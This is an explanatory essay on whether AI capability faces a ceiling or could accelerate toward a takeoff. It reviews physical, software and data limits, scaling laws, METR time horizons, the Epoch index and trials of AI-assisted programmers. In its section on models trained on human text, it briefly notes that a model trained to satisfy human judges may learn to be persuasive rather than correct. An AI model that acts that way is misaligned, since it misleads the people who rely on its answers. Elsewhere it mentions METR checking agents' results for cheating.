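Every computer needs matter and energy, and no signal inside it can travel faster than light. AI systems run on computers, and the matter and energy within reach are finite, so AI capability must be finite too. Hardly anyone disputes this argument, which sets an absolute limit.

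The dispute is over how far away the ceiling is. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows. Hutter observes that today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would transform the world beyond recognition, even though progress would then stop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, estimate that *effective compute*, which counts better software as extra computing power, could still grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, calls the mistake of taking comfort from a distant limit "bounded, therefore harmless". His example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) is a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but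 would still kill someone next to it in a fireproof suit.

Computational complexity might lower the limit on AI capability for some problems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes it in a summary of obstacles described by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so a program that examined every continuation would need roughly 900 times as much computation to look one move further ahead for each side. On problems like this, even an enormous increase in computing power improves brute-force search only slightly. Good chess programs avoid the problem by ignoring most continuations, and they became far stronger than any person without solving the game.

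Current chip technology has nearer limits. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing in more of them risks overheating, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply to only one way of making computers, and Thorstad accepts that engineers may find ways around them, but he expects growth to slow in the meantime.

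### Chalmers's defeaters and Thorstad's doubts

Chalmers argued that roughly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence unless something prevented it. Replying to critics two years later, Chalmers (2012) still argued that superintelligent systems would exist within centuries unless certain "defeating conditions" held. Hutter groups Chalmers's possible defeating conditions as follows.

| Kind of obstacle | Examples | What it would cause |
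|---|---|---|
| Structural | A limit to possible intelligence; local maxima | A ceiling, absolute in the first case and particular to a method in the second |
| Structural | Failure to take off; diminishing returns | Slow or fading progress, at any level |
| Correlation | The ability that improves itself does not bring other abilities with it | A narrow takeoff |
| Manifestation | Disasters; disinclination; active prevention | A plateau, even if much more capable AI were possible |

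A local maximum is a design that no small change can improve, although a very different design would be better. AI that improves itself in small steps could get stuck at a local maximum, above or below human ability, until somebody found a better design.

Chalmers and Hutter both thought the most likely defeater was disinclination, meaning that people or the AI systems themselves might choose not to continue, though neither thought this very likely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who takes the singularity seriously, considers an upper bound a stronger objection than the others he examines. He writes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that a superintelligent system would improve its successors if improvement were possible, but that this possibility remains speculative.

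Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond the average person's. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He objects that ideas tend to get harder to find, that hardware faces physical constraints, and that bottlenecks are likely. For example, if 90% of a program's running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the program becomes at most ten times as fast. He also points to a 1960 model that projected an infinite world population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

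Thorstad's remaining reason is that performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

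This last reason depends on the scale, as Hutter's chess example did. On the Elo scale used in chess and Go, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. When a rating rises linearly, the odds of winning therefore grow exponentially, and linear growth was enough for Go programs to surpass every human player. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns are more serious objections, but the growth models already account for diminishing returns and still produce acceleration when r is above 1.

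Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the opposing evidence. Chalmers's argument depends on each gain in intelligence bringing at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement.

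His argument gives reason to doubt a long explosion, but it does not establish how high the ceiling is. AI could still be well beyond human ability but far short of the godlike systems he has in mind.

### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because a mind cannot be improved in isolation. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and inferred that all intelligence is suited to particular problems rather than general. He added that minds depend on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild do not develop ordinary human abilities. He also argued that people do much of their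 thinking with books, computers and other people's knowledge, and that those with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power over the world.

Chollet concluded that a better brain alone would achieve little, and that intelligence grows only as civilisation does, at a roughly linear pace. On this view, the environment would set a ceiling on every kind of AI, and the ceiling would rise as the environment improved. It would be low at present, and he expected an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body to do no better than a clever person.

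In an almost line-by-line reply, Yudkowsky argued that the theorem averages over worlds without any regularities, while the real world is full of them. He compared programs that predict coin tosses. One that always gives heads a 73% chance does well only with one sort of biased coin. A better program can learn the bias of any coin by estimating the chance of heads as (M+1)/(M+N+2) after seeing M heads and N tails, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it predicts heads with a probability of about two thirds. A person can learn the bias too, and can also notice when a coin strictly alternates. None of these predictors is best in every conceivable world, but each copes with more of the situations that actually arise than the one before it. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem does not show that the human level is the highest.

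On culture, Yudkowsky's main evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. People had built up their knowledge of the game by learning from one another over generations, but the program surpassed them in three days without studying any of their games. He also argued that Chollet's reasoning would rule out the gap between people and chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee could have observed that the cleverest chimpanzees never built rockets.

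These replies refute the claim of impossibility, but part of Chollet's point still holds. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of tools. An AI system can use the tools of civilisation, but some knowledge is not yet in any book or database, and obtaining it takes experiments and experience. Yudkowsky is right that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. How much an AI system would need has to be assessed field by field, and Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the winner is always clear.

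### Models trained on human text

A more specific argument applies to language models, which learn to predict text written by people. If a model can learn only what is in the text, and the text contains only what people knew, then better training can bring the model up to about human level but not past it. This ceiling would apply only to learning by imitation. A model that reached it might still know more than any single person, because its training text includes the work of specialists in every field.

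Developers have moved beyond pure imitation by training models on problems with checkable answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so an AI system can also generate the problems. Its correct solutions then become training data that no person wrote. A later model trained on these solutions can solve harder problems and produce the next set. Human knowledge sets no upper limit on this process, and in mathematics AI has already gone beyond what people knew. In November 2026 the community behind the proof checker Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had found with the mathematician Levent Alpöge.

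The reply is strongest in mathematics because a proof checker is fast, cheap to run and almost never wrong. At one second per check, one machine can check a million attempts in under twelve days. Code is nearly as suitable because a computer can run it, but a program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug.

In biology, checking a model's answer often requires an experiment. Cells take time to grow, a drug trial can last years, and the results are noisy, so a model might get a few hundred answers marked instead of millions. Simulation helps only where scientists already understand the system well. Policy answers are even harder to check, because a government cannot run the same decade twice with different tax laws, and people may disagree about whether the outcome was good even afterwards. In such fields the training signal comes largely from human judgement, and a model trained to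 satisfy human judges may learn to be persuasive rather than correct.

Sceptics quoted by Transformer think missing data would slow even the automation of AI research. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of the necessary skill exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he expects that recording would take months, the first attempt would fail, and developers would need still more time to learn to use the material. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, says too few experts are available to design them.

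Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI to overcome the shortage by learning more from less. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data that self-driving cars have needed, so it must be possible to learn far more efficiently. If AI systems discovered how to learn that efficiently in digital settings, they might need only a little real-world data in each new field. Nobody yet knows whether a learning method developed in digital settings would transfer that well. Until one does, the human-text argument still partly applies outside mathematics and code, and AI might stay near human level for longer in those other fields.

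### Friction in the loop

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI is improving AI but doubts that the gains will compound. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he identifies three assumptions behind a fast takeoff: AI systems can keep improving their successors, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the process loses no efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three, and progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

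One source of friction is that automated research works best on a single measurable target, such as reducing a model's prediction errors. Making a leading model means balancing many targets, and a better score on one does not always make the model more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Another source of friction is that each extra AI agent adds less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents and something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of useful work for 300 or 400 every day. The agents are also similar, so they tend to try the same ideas. Finally, people in each company still decide which projects get chips and money, though Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly.

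Lambert illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, which is the arithmetic behind Thorstad's tenfold limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general version for research. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. Let L be the amount of human labour, and let σ measure how well more work on one task makes up for less on another (not, as before, how well labour replaces compute). If σ is below 1, research capacity cannot exceed

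L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

even with unlimited compute. When AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is close to 0, the limit is ten times what the people could do alone. With σ at 0.5 it is a hundred times, and if AI's share also rises to 99%, it is ten thousand times. The limit disappears once AI can do everything.

The best reply to Lambert is that much of the friction he describes comes from people having to direct the agents, judge their results and allocate resources, and it would shrink if AI learned to do those jobs. He expects AI managers to have the same trouble with large numbers of agents, but this is a prediction that experiments can test. Friction also prevents acceleration only if the losses outweigh the gains, and Lambert measures neither. His argument applies to the present way of building language models, which he doubts will produce the conceptual breakthroughs needed for new kinds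 of AI. It does not imply a ceiling below human ability, and he thinks AI could still become able to replace most remote workers.

### How far software could improve

For any given machine and set of tasks, some program is the best possible one. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls an agent that runs such a program bounded-optimal. A software-driven intelligence explosion by definition adds no hardware, so it would have to stop once it reached the best program for the existing hardware.

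Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to estimate how far away that point is. It starts from a future AI system that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The paper assumes that training this system takes about 10^28 operations. A human brain is thought to perform about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, which would make human learning about 10,000 times more efficient. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, the paper estimates that human learning is between 100 and 1 million times more efficient.

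The brain is not the best possible learner either. The paper estimates that improving its algorithm and the data it learns from could add a further 4 to 14 orders of magnitude of effective compute. It cuts the top figure to 10, because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. With the earlier gains, the total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

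The ceiling would begin to slow progress long before AI reached it. In Forethought's model, r starts at a central estimate of 1.2, after a deduction for the share of research that depends on compute, and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after two of them, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. Partly for this reason, the paper predicts a limited explosion. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would.

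The comparison with the brain is the better-supported half of the estimate, because people show that efficient learning is physically possible. But it counts only what a person learns in one lifetime. Evolution gave the brain much of its structure in advance, and AI developers may have to supply the equivalent. No working example supports the part of the estimate above the brain's level. The largest historical gain reported in the paper was a hundredfold (two orders of magnitude) improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years. Other researchers doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Davidson also agreed with a reader that neglect of data was among the model's biggest weaknesses.

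An estimate like this can therefore show that no known limit would stop software progress near the human level, but it can't be used to predict when a takeoff would end. Nor can it be used to predict how capable AI would be by then, because effective compute doesn't directly measure ability. The paper cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might yield a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. On that guess, each copy would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one. A millionfold increase is the bottom of Forethought's range, so even its lowest ceiling would leave AI far more capable than its human supervisors.

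## Trends in computing power, efficiency and measured capability

A ceiling or a takeoff should eventually show up in measurements of AI progress. Researchers measure the inputs to AI models (mainly computing power and text), how efficiently developers use them, and what the finished models can do. Growth in sales of AI chips has slowed since 2023, but models' measured abilities have improved faster.

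### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model's loss measures how poor its predictions are, and it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. By 2020 researchers had found that loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute. This regularity is a scaling law, and a simple version is

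L = F + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. F is the loss that no model can get below, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Researchers estimate k and a by training models of different sizes.

Suppose F and k are both 0.5, a is 0.05, and C is 1 for a training run that costs $1 million. The loss is then 1.000. Spending $10 million lowers it to 0.946, $100 million to 0.897 and $1 billion to 0.854. Each tenfold increase in spending lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor, F, would take about a million times as much compute.

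Returns diminish steeply when measured by loss, but small reductions in loss can still bring large gains in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to answer mathematical questions that OpenAI's researchers had thought about for years.

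One reason is that a long task requires many correct steps in a row. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it has an even chance at 138 steps, and at 0.25% it has an even chance at 277. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task the model has an even chance of finishing, although the absolute improvement gets smaller every time. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the relationship is less exact in practice, but it still explains how task length can grow exponentially while the loss curve flattens.

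Pachocki adds that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss should correspond to larger gains in intelligence. But nobody knows where the floor is, so a flattening loss curve could mean either that models are close to it or that progress has stalled. Researchers have to test the models on tasks to find out which.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and reward. Developers have used this stage to produce reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Longer working takes more computation each time somebody uses the model.

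IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, shows how much these methods added. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and the later reasoning model o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Judging by loss alone, an observer would have seen a plateau while capability was improving rapidly.

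Ord has argued in several essays that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time both require a lot of computation. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a problem with a right or wrong answer yields at most one bit of information, though it may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Pretraining on the same length of text provides a correction at every token. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from published charts that ten times as much reinforcement learning achieves about as much as three times the computation at run time. Matching a hundredfold increase at run time would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

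Run-time computation has a different drawback, which is that it must be repeated for every task. Ord's *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025) criticises graphs on which performance rises in a straight line while each mark on the horizontal axis stands for ten times as much computation as the one before. Each equal gain takes ten times as much computation as the last, although the straight line makes progress look steady. This matters for a software-driven takeoff because, if each AI researcher needs a hundred times as much computation to do good work, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many.

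These objections concern the cost of using a given method more heavily, and better methods can lower that cost. The compute used for reinforcement learning could also grow quickly while it was a small share of the total, but that period cannot recur. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Once the share reaches half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress on METR's tasks would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's results from November 2026 do not yet show a slowdown.

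Pretraining has started to improve again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI has little text it is sure its models have not seen. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to AI helping with the research.

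### Chips, power, training time and text

Further progress along these curves depends on developers' supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. A hundredfold increase takes about five years at the newer rate, compared with two and a half at the 2023 rate.

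For a while, the leading developers' computing power could grow faster than the total for all AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. They could buy or rent a larger share of the rest, but that would be a one-time gain.

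Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged power and chip manufacturing to be the tightest physical limits, but still expected training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations to be feasible by 2030. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a run of that size would use at least 2,000 times as many.

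Developers can also train for longer on the same chips, but only up to a point. A long run is stuck with the chips and methods it began with, so a shorter run that starts later can overtake it. Suppose the available chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year. A run that lasts T years and must finish on a given date then achieves effective compute proportional to

T × g^(−T)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/ln g years, where g is the combined factor by which algorithms and chips improve each year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the chips stay the same, the best length is nearly seven months. If the chips also improve 2.5-fold a year, it is about four and a half months. Some runs already take three months or more, so lengthening them can add little. Epoch AI used similar reasoning in 2025 to predict that training runs would stop getting longer around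 2027. Developers who can change their methods in the middle of a run have more room to lengthen their runs.

Human text will probably be the first input to run short. To use compute well in pretraining, developers have to increase the amount of text along with the size of the model, and a hundredfold increase in compute requires roughly ten times as much text. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Developers can train on good text several times, generate new material or put more of their compute into reinforcement learning. These remedies work best in mathematics and programming, so a shortage of text might slow progress in other abilities first.

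### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two.

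In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that efficiency and compute are not independent, in which case researchers can't simply multiply their growth rates. An earlier study had estimated the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured the effect. Even after adding improvements from other papers, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* summarises the finding as a gap between the two designs that widens as developers scale up.

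A small difference in the exponent of a scaling law is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.05) with an old algorithm and as C^(−0.06) with a new one. To match the new algorithm at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2. The new algorithm is therefore ten times as efficient as the old one at 100,000 units of compute and a hundred times as efficient at 10 billion, with no change to either algorithm. A researcher who compared only the largest models of each year would record this increase as continuing algorithmic progress, but it would stop if compute stopped growing.

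This supports the worry that past returns to research would not carry over to a takeoff without new hardware. But the work by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023, and they did not test many of the techniques in more recent models. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3, for example, each contain 256 specialised sub-networks but use only eight of them for any one token, which saves a lot of computation.

Figures from inside Anthropic suggest that recent progress has depended less on compute than outsiders assumed. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outside researchers calculate efficiency by comparing a model's ability with its estimated compute, so if those estimates are too high, efficiency has improved faster than they calculated. Anthropic may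 not be typical, though. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what models can do is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR checks the results for cheating.

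METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability that the agent completes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and s describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and s is 1, the agent succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then only 30 minutes.

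The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. An agent also does not have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

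In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks, and estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two endpoints alone imply about 4.2 months, but this figure is only approximate because the endpoints come from different sets of tasks.

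Earlier estimates suggest the pace has increased. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) compared the doubling times up to August 2025.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | about 210 days | 3.3-fold | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
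| Latest estimate, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | Kinniment and colleagues |

The figures for short periods are based on few models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a possible doubling time of four months for 2024, much shorter than Greenblatt's figure for the same year.

### Criticisms of the time horizon

The most common complaint about METR's benchmark is that its tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: software marks every answer, agents do not have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage.

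METR concedes most of this. It compares an agent with a new employee or a freelance contractor who knows nothing about the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that about half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and uses company records to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real research tasks is growing.

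METR defends the trend by arguing that other kinds of work show similar exponential growth, though from very different starting levels. It examined data on tasks including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, but much of that data was less reliable than its own. If the gap between tidy and messy work is a constant factor, it delays a given ability without changing the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold gap delays it by a year. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay will grow too.

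Some of METR's latest tasks require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is closer to choosing a research direction than to writing code, so these failures are directly relevant to estimating how soon AI could do research unaided.

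Other critics question METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR's contractors have about five years' experience on average, and only a few people attempt each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon does not change the growth rate. The trend would change if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

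Individual estimates become very uncertain when a model can do nearly every task in the test. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task might have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

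The November tasks extend the range, but longer tests are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to attempt one.

A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the rise from GPT-4's four minutes in 2023 to o1's 40 minutes in late 2024 falls within this easier range, so progress in those years was probably less impressive than it looks on the chart, and the speed-up since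 then is probably more impressive.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI progress can appear to plateau on a benchmark because scores are nearing the highest the test allows. Lee notes that on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Scores then rose slowly to about 90%, but around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered correctly every time would not score much above 93%. Researchers have to link old tests to new ones to track progress over many years.

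Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with item response theory, a method that also underlies some school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both together so that they best predict which questions each model answers correctly. The probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. A model one unit better has a 73% chance, and one two units better has 88%. Two models need not take the same tests, provided other models connect the tests they took. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

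Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether the pace of AI progress had changed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted later models' results. Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and a combined measure of mathematics all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

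The acceleration may be narrow. Epoch AI warns that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest. Its fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

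More recent figures roughly agree with METR's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, which would make the doubling times about 4.3 and 3.7 months. The agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on programming.

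Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing scale measures ability in equal units. One degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. He concludes that such scores cannot show whether AI is improving exponentially or reaching a limit. His objection applies less to predictions about tasks, such as when an agent will be able to do a month of programming, because they do not depend on the units of a general scale.

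### How early a bend would be visible

As of late 2026, none of the main capability trends is levelling off. This is good evidence that programming and mathematics have not already plateaued, but much weaker evidence that they won't in a year or two. METR does not fit S-curves to its data because tiny changes in the early part of the curve would enormously change the estimated ceiling.

If time horizons followed a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 270 hours, growth at 27 hours would be only 10% slower than without a ceiling, with a doubling time of 4.0 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler's changes to the analysis moved doubling times by almost that much. About 11 months later, the horizon would reach 135 hours and growth would have slowed by half. A ceiling at ten times today's level could be very hard to detect now but become obvious within a year.

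An upward bend is equally hard to spot at first. If each doubling took 76% as long as the last, as in the 17-month timetable, and the first took 3.6 months, two doublings would take 6.3 months, compared with 7.2 at a constant pace. The difference would be clear after four doublings, which would take 10 months instead of 14.4, but by then the horizon would be 16 times as long. One uncertain measurement could hide the change for even longer. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a 13-fold range, which is over a year of progress at the latest rate.

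The supply figures point to slower growth in compute and scarcer text around 2027 and 2028, which gives some advance warning of a slowdown. But capabilities improved faster even as growth in chip sales slowed, so a shortage of one input need not produce a plateau. Faster progress is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a new method that will soon run out of easy gains or from AI systems that are starting to speed up their own development. Reasoning models arrived alongside more reinforcement learning and more computation at run time, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

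## Experiments on AI doing AI research

A takeoff requires AI systems that can do research, and benchmark trends are only indirect evidence of that ability. Some researchers have tested it more directly, by timing programmers with and without AI or by giving AI agents research problems to work on alone. AI slowed people down in the earliest of these experiments, but in one of the latest it did better than the best of a group of experts.

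### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial conducted for METR in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to work without AI.

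The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had expected savings of nearly 40%.

The conditions did not favour AI, because the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and fewer than half the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. The models they tested are now long out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The programmers' mistaken beliefs about their own speed matter more today, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from staff reporting on their own productivity.

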